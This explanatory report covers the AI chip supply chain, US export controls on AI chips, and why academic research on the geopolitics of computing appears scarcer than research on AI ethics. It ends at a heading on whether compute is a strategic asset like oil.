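# Research gaps in the geopolitics of computing: chips, compute supply and state competition

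## How AI chips are made, sold and controlled

The geopolitics of computing is the competition between states over compute, which means the computing power available to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, and the chips and data centres that supply it. American companies design most of the world's AI chips, a Taiwanese company manufactures nearly all of the best ones, and the US government decides which AI chips may go to China. China has responded by building its own chip industry. Other governments subsidise data centres, bargain for access to chips, or try to find out how many chips they have.

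Many of these decisions rest on incomplete evidence. A research gap in this field is a question that decisions depend on but for which adequate data, methods or studies do not exist. Knowing how a chip is made, and at which points a government can block it, helps show where the gaps are.

### From design to data centre

An AI chip is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first developed to draw images on screens. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that GPUs suit AI because AI models work mainly by multiplying grids of numbers, and a GPU has many small cores that apply one instruction to many numbers at once. Since 2017 Nvidia, the leading designer, has added units that multiply small grids in a single operation. Each of the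 earliest units performed 64 multiply-and-add steps per tick of the chip's clock.

Nvidia designs the B200, a Blackwell-generation GPU released in 2024, in California but does not manufacture it. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, Nvidia accounts for about half of the roughly 20 million AI chips that the five largest designers had shipped by late 2025, and for over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use. Google ships the second-largest number of chips, called TPUs, and keeps most of them for its own data centres. Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei follow. Huawei's Ascend series made up roughly 6% of chips in 2025.

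Lithography machines use light to print a chip's circuits onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes EUV machines. These machines print one small field at a time, and the size of the field limits the size of a die, the single piece of silicon that carries a circuit. Nvidia's designs had grown close to that limit, so the company now joins several dies into one Blackwell GPU. Chinese firms are developing an older type of machine that uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Liu (2026) reported in *China’s DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* that analysts do not think this endangers ASML's dominance and see more danger in a US intervention.

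Chips are made in fabrication plants, or fabs, and the main firm is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). According to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), TSMC held 72.5% of the whole contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, as measured by the research firm TrendForce. Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) puts the next largest firms, South Korea's Samsung and China's SMIC, at 5.9% and 5.4%. That market includes many simple chips. TSMC's share of the most advanced chips, which is the figure that matters for AI, is roughly 90% according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. Most of TSMC's fabs are in Taiwan. Its first plant in Arizona now produces four-nanometre-class chips, and the company plans five more there, though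 a new fab takes two to four years to build and sometimes longer.

A finished processor die needs far more memory than it has. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) provides this in stacks of memory dies that deliver data fast enough to keep the processor busy. HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip. Making it takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as making ordinary memory, and repeated busts in the memory business have reduced the number of significant producers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three main ones. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* gives their shares of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 as 50% for SK Hynix and 33% for Samsung, both South Korean, and 18% for Micron of the United States. Samsung may since have overtaken SK Hynix. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports an estimate by the investment bank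 Bernstein that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter and SK Hynix $7.6 billion. Bernstein derived these figures from export statistics for the Korean provinces where the two firms produce, which is a rough method.

The memory then goes to TSMC, which mounts it next to the processor dies on a common base. Nearly every major AI chip uses TSMC's technique for this, called chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS). For a time, packaging helped limit how fast the industry could make AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor dies. Smartphones had historically taken far more of those dies, and AI companies could get more by outbidding phone makers. By May 2026, AI companies were running out of room to do this. TSMC's three-nanometre lines, which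 make the newest AI chips, had run at around 70% of capacity in early 2025, but CNAS found that they had run near or above 100% since late 2025.

A packaged chip goes into a server, a rack-mounted computer that holds several of them. The largest assembler is Foxconn, the Taiwanese company best known for assembling iPhones. Its chairman, Young Liu, told CNBC in October 2026 that it had about 40% of the world market for AI servers and might reach 45% in 2027, according to ifeng's *富士康董事长刘扬伟：要拿下50%AI服务器市场，产能已被预订一空* (2026). The 40% figure is the company's own, and Liu has an interest in promoting its target of half the market. *Foxconn targets 50% control of global AI server market* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a manufacturing push in the United States as part of the plan to reach that target.

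Finished chips are installed in data centres. Each chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and cooling and other overheads roughly double the site's total power demand. Five American companies (Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) planned almost $700 billion of capital spending for 2026, most of it for AI infrastructure. Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs records to estimate that, since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

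Several steps on this route are chokepoints, meaning they have so few suppliers that whoever controls them can cut others off. ASML is one, TSMC is another, and the three HBM makers together form a third. TSMC and the HBM makers are largely in East Asia, so a single regional crisis could disrupt both.

### Counting compute

Chips differ so much in speed that a plain count of them means little. Epoch AI therefore converts every stock of chips into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines the conversion this way:

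H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

"8-bit" refers to how many binary digits the chip uses to store each number. AI companies have found that models work well with low-precision numbers, and 8 bits is now a common choice. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Huawei's Ascend 910B has about a third of the H100's computing performance. If that ratio holds for 8-bit work, one million 910Bs count as about 330,000 H100e, about a seventh of the total for one million TPUv7s.

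H100e is based on peak speeds from specification sheets, but real chips often wait for data from their memory or from other chips, so peak and actual performance can differ greatly. Epoch AI calculated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown only 2.6-fold. H100e is still the best common unit for comparing countries, although it does not measure useful work.

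### Why states restrict chips rather than data or algorithms

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone who has a copy can make another at almost no cost, and the original owner still has theirs. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute differs in four ways. It is detectable, because training a large model takes thousands of chips in a building that uses a great deal of power. It is excludable, because chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold. It is quantifiable, because chips can be counted and their speeds are known. And its supply chain is extremely concentrated, so a government needs the cooperation of only a handful of firms.

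The claim about concentration is the best supported of these, as the market shares above show. The others hold in principle but less well in practice. Smugglers do get chips across borders, and Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e had reached China this way by the end of 2025. The width of that range also suggests that a country's stock of chips is hard to count, even though a single chip's performance can be measured precisely. Even for legal sales, Epoch AI has to rely on company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, and most of its 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two.

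Governments can also restrict finished models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how, in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. The order worked only because the models ran on servers Anthropic controlled. If the company had published them for download, a licence requirement could not have recovered the copies people already had. Chip shipments, by contrast, have a named recipient and an address, so a government can refuse one buyer without cutting off the rest.

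### How a US export control works

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to send goods, software or technology to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules. An exporter must check what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it, because any one of these can make a licence necessary.

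BIS classifies AI chips for export control mainly by a performance threshold. It measures total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit width of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. The main threshold in the October 2023 rules is 4,800, so an H100 needs a licence for export to China. Nvidia designed a slower chip for Chinese customers, the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400, and could sell it there without a licence until April 2025, when the US government began requiring one.

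A fixed numerical threshold also becomes more restrictive over time. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, so a chip just under the threshold falls further behind the best ones each year. They put the gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips at 23.6 times, and calculated that newly proposed policy changes could shrink it to 3.54 times. Whoever sets the threshold is in effect choosing how many years behind the buyer should be, and has to revisit that choice as chips improve.

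A separate instrument, the Entity List, covers named buyers. Most exports of US technology to an organisation on this BIS list need a licence, even if the items meet no performance threshold. BIS can list a company for what it believes the company does, regardless of the rules for the company's country.

An exporter that needs a licence can still sell if BIS approves its application. BIS decides under a stated review policy, which may be a presumption of refusal or a case-by-case judgment. Changing that policy can therefore open or close a market even if the threshold stays the same. Some controls also depend on what the exporter knows about the eventual use, and the duty to obtain a licence extends to later resale. Diversion, the movement of controlled chips to a buyer or country that the licence or rule does not allow, typically happens during resale, when the original seller no longer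 knows where the chips are.

US export controls would achieve little if they applied only within US borders, because TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan. They therefore also cover foreign-made goods in two cases. First, a foreign product is controlled if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value. Second, under the foreign direct product rule, a product can need a US licence if the factory that made it relied on certain US technology, software or equipment, even if the product contains no American parts. Practically every advanced fab uses American tools, so Washington could use this rule to restrict Huawei's access to TSMC and push the company into a separate manufacturing chain. Several US allies also control exports of chipmaking equipment such as EUV machines.

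For a long time, export controls did not cover remote access, which means using chips in a data centre abroad through a cloud service. The chips don't cross the user's border, so rules about shipments hardly apply.

### The main US rules since 2019

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes the controls since October 2022 as expanding "in fits and starts". The principal dates are these:

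- **May 2019:** BIS adds Huawei to the Entity List.
- **October 2022:** BIS restricts sales of advanced AI chips, and of equipment for making them, to China as a whole.
- **October 2023:** BIS tightens the chip rules, which now cover slower models that Nvidia had designed for China.
- **January 2025:** BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that would have sorted countries into tiers.
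- **April 2025:** The US government requires a licence for Nvidia's H20.
- **May 2025:** BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **January 2026:** BIS allows case-by-case export to China of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, chips that IFP, a US think tank, places one generation behind each designer's best.
- **November 2026:** BIS formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule and extends licensing to remote access, so that, as BIS (2026) puts it, data centres in third countries cannot serve as a way round the existing restrictions.

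## Why AI ethics draws more academic research than the geopolitics of computing

AI ethics is the study of fairness, accountability, transparency, privacy and harm in AI systems. The field has its own conferences, the best known being FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society). Research on how states compete over compute seems to have no equivalent conferences, and some academics think their colleagues have neglected the subject.

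*Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (Arnez-Jordan, Ullstein and colleagues, 2026) describes semiconductors as "largely absent" from FAccT, AIES and two older conferences on how people use computers, CHI and CSCW. This claim is background to the paper's study, and the main text gives no count to support it. It may well be true of those four conferences, but it is harder to establish whether academics in general have neglected chips, because the existing surveys each measured something else.

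### How large AI ethics is

In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) went through all 535 papers that FAccT and AIES had published from 2018, when both conferences began, to 2021, and analysed 526 of them. The two conferences together published about 100 papers in 2018 and 180 in 2021. Most of the growth came from FAccT, which grew from roughly 16 papers a year to roughly 80.

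In most cases two people independently read a paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion. They recorded whether it dealt with a real application or an abstract problem, how far it discussed groups that AI harms, and whether it named those groups. About half the papers dealt with a real application, and the groups they named most often were racial groups and women. Nobody recorded whether a paper was about hardware, so we can't tell from the data how many were. Birhane and colleagues mention a paper on China's Social Credit System that their scheme could not handle. They found it compelling but hard to translate into the "fairness" template that most papers at the two conferences seem to follow. A paper on export controls would presumably have fitted no better.

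Tahaei, Constantinides and colleagues (2023) sorted 164 papers by theme in *A Systematic Literature Review of Human-Centered, Ethical, and Responsible AI*. In May 2023 they searched FAccT, AIES, CHI and CSCW for full papers that contained "responsible AI", "ethical AI", "human-centered AI" or a close variant, and kept the relevant ones. Governance came up in 94 papers, fairness in 71, explainability in 41, human flourishing in 23, privacy in 19 and security in 10. A paper could have several themes, so the numbers add up to more than 164. Governance here mostly means guidelines for how AI systems should behave and tools for auditing them.

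The absence of chips from the six themes proves little, because the sample would have included a paper about who may buy Nvidia's GPUs only if that paper used a phrase like "responsible AI". Tahaei and colleagues suggest that security may have come last because security researchers have long had their own conferences and send their papers there. The same could be true of people who write about chips.

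Journals show a similar pattern on a larger scale. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act*, searched the Web of Science, a database of academic publications, in October 2024 and found over 220,000 studies on AI. About 6,000 of them, under 3%, also mentioned governance or regulation. Only 510 dealt with the kinds of AI system that the European Union's AI Act bans or classes as high-risk, and the central keywords in those were education, ethics and ChatGPT. The Act covers uses of AI such as policing, hiring and grading students, so a search based on its categories would not turn up research on the chip trade.

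The largest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research publications for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 articles on AI safety published between 2018 and 2023, about 2% of all AI research. ETO defines AI safety very broadly. The research clusters it lists in *The state of global AI safety research* include algorithmic fairness and gender bias, so the count probably covers a good part of AI ethics.

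### How much social science there is on chips

The closest thing to a count of social science research on chips is *Managing Technological Sovereignty*, a literature review by Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026). It examined 104 core articles from the Web of Science on semiconductor policy and regional chip industries. That figure is not comparable to the 535 papers that two ethics conferences published in four years. Birhane and colleagues included everything the conferences published, whereas Cai and colleagues reviewed a core set of articles to explain why similar policies succeed in one region and fail in another.

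One would expect to find research on a contest over chips in international relations, the branch of political science that studies how states deal with each other. In *AI Technologies and International Relations*, Bode (2024) reviewed what scholars in that field have written about AI and found four established themes: the balance of power, disinformation, governance and ethics. Chips could fit under the balance of power, but judging by the works Bode cites, scholars who write about AI and power write mainly about weapons. None of the titles in the review's 46 notes mentions chips, semiconductors or export controls. Bode also identifies three newer themes, including which actors matter, which could cover companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

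Baele, Bukhari and colleagues (2024), in *AI IR*, call the literature on AI in international relations "thriving yet still fragmented". They name autonomous weapons, synthetic images and text, and "intelligent systems" as example technologies. Neither of these reviews counts publications, and both take AI as their subject. A scholar who studies the chip trade may classify that work as research on trade or on Taiwan, in which case a review of AI research would miss it.

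The main English-language political science journals published about 3,500 articles in 2003 and almost 10,000 in 2023, on subjects from civil war to lobbying. Topics this broad don't isolate research on chips, since an article on export controls would be split among trade, security and US foreign policy. Political scientists may therefore have written a fair amount about chips that doesn't appear in any existing survey.

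### Engineering papers are a different matter

Chip engineering, by contrast, is an enormous field. The National Science Board's *Semiconductor Research Publication Output and International Collaboration* (2025) puts the world's output at 91,631 articles in 2023, more than three times the figure for 2002. Two counts by ETO, an older one in *The state of global chip research* and a current one in *Chip design and fabrication*, give very different totals:

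| Count | Period | Articles | Chinese share | US share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Board | 2023 only | 91,631 | 42% | 6% |
| ETO, older count | 2018–2023 | about 475,000 | 34% | 15% |
| ETO, current count | 2019–2024 | roughly 94,000 | 22% | 13% |

The current ETO page gives no total. The 94,000 follows from its figures for China, 20,786 articles and a 22% share.

Some of the differences arise because the National Science Board includes anything that a publisher's database links to one of 89 concepts with "semiconductors" in the name, while ETO looks for articles on designing and making chips. The National Science Board also splits credit for international papers between countries, while ETO gives each country full credit.

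The gap between ETO's own two counts is much stranger. Although their periods overlap by five years, the second total is a fifth of the first, and the count for the Chinese Academy of Sciences fell from 14,387 articles to 748. In *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, ETO reports that it has improved its data on authors' institutions and expanded its classification of research fields, but does not explain the fall. If a specialist organisation's count of one well-defined field can change this much, rough comparisons between two loosely defined fields deserve little trust.

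China publishes the most in all three counts. Seven of the ten most productive organisations in ETO's current table are Chinese, most of them universities, compared with nine in the older count. China's lead is less clear among the most-cited articles. In the older count, 50% of those articles had Chinese authors and 22% had American authors, while in the current one the United States is slightly ahead, with 1,719 articles to China's 1,679.

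These papers are about materials, circuits and manufacturing. A government can use them to judge how far a rival's scientists have got, but a paper on a new transistor does not address whether an export control works or what a country should do if it loses access to GPUs. The amount of "chip research" therefore does not show that academics have paid attention to the geopolitics of chips.

### How a direct count would work

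No published survey appears to count research on AI ethics and on the geopolitics of computing by the same method. Such a survey would not be especially hard to make, because the techniques exist. ETO explains in *New features* that keyword searches are brittle because researchers use different words for the same thing, and the words change. To find papers on chips, it instead used a commercial language model with a chain of prompts to pick out relevant articles from a set of candidates, then checked the results against papers that experts had labelled. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* describes a similar exercise, which used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted by the three main machine learning conferences since 2019. It classed 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety.

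For the two fields at issue here, someone would first have to write a definition of each and decide which publications to search. Conference proceedings would have to be included along with journals, since AI ethics appears largely in the former and social science on chips largely in the latter. The model would then read each title and abstract and assign the paper to one field, to both or to neither. Experts would label a random sample by hand to find out how often the model was wrong, and use the result to correct the total:

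estimated papers = papers the model labelled × share of those labels that are right ÷ share of relevant papers the model found

Suppose the model assigned 1,000 papers to the geopolitics of computing, 80% of those labels were right, and the model found two-thirds of all the papers on the topic. The estimate would be 1,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.667, or about 1,200 papers.

The definitions would probably affect the count more than the model would. Someone would have to decide whether a study of water pollution from a Taiwanese fab counts, and whether a paper on African universities' ability to afford GPUs belongs to ethics, geopolitics or both. Language matters too, because ETO leaves out articles without English titles or abstracts. If Chinese political scientists publish on chip policy mainly in Chinese, a count like ETO's would miss that work.

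Even a perfect count of papers would not show how much research is enough. Thousands of organisations use AI to make decisions about people, and each use can raise its own question of fairness, while a handful of governments make most of the decisions about AI chips. There would probably be fewer papers on the geopolitics of chips even if academics cared about both subjects equally.

### Secret data and cheap data

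This section assumes that the imbalance is real. Nobody seems to have tested its possible causes directly, for instance by asking researchers why they chose their subjects. The evidence for each cause is therefore indirect, and for some there is hardly any.

The most obvious possible explanation is the availability of data. AI ethics has had a famous public example since 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Birhane and colleagues found that ProPublica's study was among the works cited most often in papers at FAccT and AIES, and researchers have repeatedly used its dataset to test new measures of fairness. Other work in the field needs no dataset. Of the 164 papers that Tahaei and colleagues reviewed, 85 were qualitative, using methods such as interviews, workshops and user studies, which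 a doctoral student can carry out on a small budget.

Chip companies publish much less about their work. Arnez-Jordan and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of semiconductor workplaces in which a third of the chemical products contained at least one trade-secret ingredient. They also cite legal research on how leading firms use secrecy clauses and non-disclosure agreements to keep their suppliers quiet. ETO warns that much chip research happens inside companies and never reaches a journal. Data on where finished chips end up is also poor, as the wide range of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate shows.

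Secrecy probably does more to explain why research on the geopolitics of computing has so few reliable numbers than why it has so few papers. The scarcity of data on chips is well established, but the claim that it keeps academics away is an inference. AI companies are also secretive about their models and training data, and AI ethics grew anyway. Researchers can also use interviews to study chips. Arnez-Jordan and colleagues based their whole study on a two-day workshop with 18 people.

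### Conferences, jobs and money

The evidence better supports the view that AI ethics grew because it had institutions. Birhane and colleagues list several that appeared within a few years: the two conferences, ethics courses in computing departments, a requirement at the machine learning conference NeurIPS that authors discuss the broader impact of their work, and ethics boards and research teams at large technology companies. These give young researchers somewhere to publish, teach or work.

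Companies also pay for academic research on AI, and Tahaei and colleagues worry that this money influences which questions academics ask. They cite a study of 149 academics at four prestigious North American universities. Among those whose funding was known, about half had received money from large technology companies such as Google and Microsoft. The figure covers AI research in general, so it does not show that companies favor ethics over chips when they fund research.

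Scholars who study chip policy publish in a more scattered set of journals. The review by Cai and colleagues is due to appear in a journal about research metrics, and other articles have appeared in journals of international business and political economy. Political science is the most natural home for the subject, but younger political scientists have reasons to be cautious. American universities award more doctorates in political science and public policy each year than there are permanent academic jobs to fill. More than 85% of the articles in the leading journals are now quantitative, up from 70% in 2003, which favors subjects with large datasets. Papers that combine topics in unusual ways tend to attract more citations over time, but they are no more likely than others to appear in a highly ranked journal. Chip policy could face the same difficulty as environmental politics, whose specialists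 have struggled to get into the most prestigious journals even though research on it has grown greatly over two decades.

The best-supported explanation is that AI ethics has a dedicated conference, though it is unclear which came first, the conference or the interest. Researchers presumably founded FAccT because many of them already cared about fairness in AI, and the conference then made it easier for others to enter the field. If the geopolitics of computing lacks a conference, low interest may be part of the reason as well as a result.

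### The need for several kinds of expertise

To study an export control properly, a researcher has to understand how a performance threshold affects a chip's usefulness, how an American rule can apply to a factory in Taiwan, and what Chinese companies and ministries are publishing in Chinese. Probably few people have all three kinds of knowledge, but no one has counted them or shown that their scarcity holds the field back.

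There is evidence that research on chips is fragmented. Cai and colleagues found that one part of the literature deals with competition between states and another with the strategies of firms, with little connecting the two. In *Scoping Review of AI, Metrology, and ESG in the Semiconductor Sector*, Liao and Ang looked at 1,465 documents on AI, measurement and sustainability in chipmaking and also found a "highly fragmented" body of work. Arnez-Jordan and colleagues likewise complain that specialists tend to study the chip industry's environmental, labour and political problems separately.

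Burton, in *Theories of AI and the Necessity of Moving Between Disciplines*, asks whether AI needs new theories of international relations or whether the old ones will do. One old theory is the security dilemma, the idea that one state's build-up of offensive capabilities frightens others into building up theirs, which leads to an arms race. A political scientist can apply this idea to AI without knowing how GPU packaging works. That may be why so much of the literature is about arms races and weapons and so little is about supply chains, although this is a guess.

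AI ethics also combines many disciplines, yet it has grown quickly. Birhane and colleagues describe a field of "plural, overlapping, competing, and at times contradictory" values and methods, whose members include computer scientists, philosophers and scholars of race and gender. The difference may be that the disciplines in AI ethics are easier to combine. A philosopher can contribute to a debate about fairness with little mathematics, whereas a trade lawyer who misreads a chip's specifications may get a rule's effect entirely wrong.

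### Rules that change quickly, and few of them

US chip policy can change faster than academics can publish. BIS gave up enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule four months after it came out. A workshop that Arnez-Jordan and colleagues held in early 2025 led to a paper in August 2026, about a year and a half later. The EU's AI Act was much easier to study because it was proposed in April 2021 and finalised in 2024, which gave scholars three years to debate a public text before it became law.

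The speed at which export controls change can hardly explain the whole gap in research. Academic publication is sometimes quick. Cai and colleagues submitted their review on 6 December 2025, and the journal provisionally accepted it ten weeks later. Generative AI has changed at least as fast as export controls, yet Kim and colleagues found that ChatGPT was one of the central keywords in research on AI governance. Economists can also learn from a rule that no longer applies by measuring what it did while it was in force. Fast-changing rules make academic work less useful to officials who need an answer this month, but the idea that they discourage academics from starting such work is conjecture.

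The small number of cases is another possible obstacle. The United States has made only a few major changes to its chip controls since 2019. Most had the same target, and several overlapped in time, so their effects are difficult to separate. Researchers who study unfair algorithms have many systems to compare and can often run the same test on each. Some questions about chips involve only one case. For example, researchers cannot observe what would have happened if the United States had never restricted Huawei, or if different export rules had applied to Taiwan.

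No survey shows that this deters researchers, and there are ways to work around it. Economists who study export controls compare companies affected by the rules with similar companies that were not, which gives them many observations from one policy. This method works for questions about firms, such as whether they spend more on research, but it is much less useful for questions about states, such as whether chip controls make a war more likely.

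### What think tanks do and what universities do

Much of the basic information about AI chips comes from groups outside universities, such as Epoch AI, CNAS and IFP, and from market research firms. In Europe, the think tank Interface published *Who is developing the chips of the future?* (2023), a study of who carries out chip research and development. Interface points out that chip companies spend more than 16% of their revenue on research and development, so a ranking of countries by their universities' papers leaves out much of the innovation.

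Think tanks and independent research groups tend to count chips, track the rules and propose new ones, while academics tend to review the literature, develop theories and use statistics to study the effects of policies. The two groups overlap. CSET, for which ETO's staff count research papers, is both a think tank and part of a university.

Think tanks may have drawn the subject away from universities, or they may have filled a gap left by universities' lack of interest. A think tank can publish within weeks and can hire an engineer, a lawyer and a Chinese speaker for one project, regardless of discipline. Researchers who want to influence export controls may also prefer to work at one. But the existence of think tank reports is equally consistent with both explanations. A study could help distinguish them by tracking where people who wrote doctoral theses on chips or export controls went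 to work, and why. No such study seems to exist.

The division affects what the literature counts mean, whichever explanation is right. The Web of Science and Scopus databases mainly cover journals and conference proceedings, so they usually omit work such as a think tank's estimate of China's chip stock. Anyone who judges the field by academic papers alone will therefore underestimate how much is known. But a think tank does not have to satisfy anonymous referees before it publishes, and it may depend on funders who have views about policy. Its estimates are also hard to check if no other organisation has the data and staff to produce them.

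### Whether the neglect is out of date

Some of the surveys may be too old to capture research on the US chip controls of October 2022. Birhane and colleagues read papers from no later than 2021, before the controls existed. Tahaei and colleagues ran their search seven months after the controls began, which left little time to complete and publish a study. Bode's review is more recent, from 2024, and Kim and colleagues searched in October of that year.

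Economists and political scientists have meanwhile written in business and political economy journals about the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 American law that subsidises chip factories, and about how the United States uses its position in the chip supply chain against China. Economists have also begun to measure how export controls affect innovation at Chinese companies. By the end of 2025, there was enough research on semiconductor policy to need a systematic review, and Cai and colleagues reviewed 104 articles. The claim that academics ignore chips was probably truer in 2021 than it is in late 2026.

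Even if research on chips has multiplied since 2022, it could still be a small fraction of research on AI ethics, which has probably grown too. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* counted machine learning conference papers and found that safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. AI safety is not the same as AI ethics, but the two overlap, so it would be surprising if safety research had grown this fast and ethics research had not grown at all.

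### Whether chips are part of AI ethics

Another objection is that the comparison should not treat AI ethics and the geopolitics of computing as separate subjects. Arnez-Jordan and colleagues argue that hardware is itself an ethical question. In their view, fairness, accountability and access, the main concerns of AI ethics, arise long before anyone trains a model, because they depend on which regions can make chips, which workers' health suffers from making them, and which countries cannot get them.

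The study behind this argument was a workshop in a European country with nine people from industry, five from universities and four from policy. Sony and the chipmaker Infineon helped organise it. Over two days, small groups listed problems along the supply chain, rated how likely and serious each one was, and proposed remedies. They then imagined a good future for the industry and who would have to do what to reach it. Four researchers coded the worksheets into nine areas of difficulty and eleven kinds of recommendation, and looked for places where a problem in one area made another worse.

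When several regions each build their own chip factories to avoid depending on one another, they duplicate the industry's water and energy use and its emissions of long-lasting chemicals. High capital costs and export restrictions together shut smaller and poorer countries out of AI. Companies defend secrecy as protection for their designs, but it also hides working conditions and pollution. Participants' proposals included a traffic-light label for the emissions from making a device, cooperation agreements between places such as Europe and Taiwan, and funding to spread chipmaking expertise to countries that lack it.

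The workshop provides limited evidence about the chip industry because it records the opinions of 18 people, half of them from industry and most of them based in Germany or elsewhere in Europe. Arnez-Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that the group was not diverse. Nobody at the workshop measured how much extra water a duplicated supply chain uses, or how many AI projects in poorer countries have failed for lack of chips. But the argument that ethicists should care about hardware can be made without those numbers, because it depends only on the premise that the distribution of chips affects who benefits from AI and who is harmed, which is hard to deny.

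If AI ethicists accept the argument, some research on the geopolitics of computing will also be AI ethics research, and counts that assign each paper to only one field will be misleading. AIES has covered state competition since its first conference in 2018, which included a paper on the dangers of talking about AI as a race for strategic advantage. Ethicists would also bring questions that specialists in export controls rarely put first, such as how a restriction aimed at China affects a university in a country that neither makes chips nor threatens anyone. To answer such questions, they would need information on where chips go and who uses them, which think tanks and economists are also short of.

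## Whether computing power is a strategic resource like oil

Much of the theory behind this subject is older than the US chip controls of October 2022. For years, data was the ingredient of AI that people compared to oil. CSET observed in *Foreign Affairs* that this comparison appeared everywhere from technology marketing to presidential primaries, while policy discussions treated compute as "a boring commodity, unworthy of serious attention".

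Commentators now compare chips to oil. If compute works like oil, a government should build up reserves and expect an embargo to hurt within months, but that advice could be wrong if compute works differently.

### Hwang's argument of 2018

Hwang (2018) was one of the first people to make the case for watching compute. In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that rivalry between states over machine learning would largely become rivalry over the chip supply chain.

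He starts from what a state can control. A government would struggle to keep machine learning research, software or specialists from a rival, because researchers published their methods openly, anyone could download the main software tools, and more people learned to use them each year. But chips came from a few companies with large, fixed factories. TSMC had 59% of the contract chipmaking market in 2016, and Nvidia had 72.8% of the GPU market in late 2017.

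Hwang also expected compute to become more valuable, because researchers were finding ways to use it in place of data. A robot arm could practise on simulated objects. AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, reached champion level at Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, without records of human games.

Governments were already acting on similar ideas. China's 2014 plan for its chip industry called for $100 billion to $150 billion in public and private investment. The United States restricted sales of processors to sites associated with China's Tianhe-2 supercomputer in 2015 and later blocked several Chinese attempts to buy chip companies.

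Hwang's prediction that export controls would play a significant role has held up well. He also thought Taiwan's trade and investment policies would matter more once China could no longer buy American chip companies. In practice, the United States has been able to restrict TSMC's sales through its own foreign direct product rule.

He warned that the argument might not hold forever. Methods that learn from fewer examples could reduce the need for compute, and a country that feared losing access to chips would have a strong reason to develop such methods.

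### What makes an asset strategic

Politicians call many things strategic, from steel to biotechnology, and often mean only that they are important. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, propose a stricter test:

strategic level of an asset = importance × externality × nationalisation

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. Externalities matter here because companies, or single branches of the armed forces, will pay too little attention to effects on the rest of the country. Nationalisation is the degree to which the cost or benefit falls on one country and not on its rivals; the term does not refer to state ownership here.

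Because the three factors multiply, an asset that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. The M240 machine gun is essential to an infantry platoon, but most countries can easily make or buy one, so the government has no externality to correct. A new brewing technique might give its inventor a lasting lead, but beer has little effect on national power. Published basic science is important and benefits many people besides its authors, but rival countries can read it too.

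Ding and Dafoe do not say how to quantify the three factors. They offer the formula as a diagnostic tool, and accept that nobody can fully test whether states that identify strategic assets correctly become richer and stronger, because many other things affect wealth and power. The formula is useful because it requires officials who call something strategic to explain which externality is involved.

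### Three strategic logics, applied to AI chips

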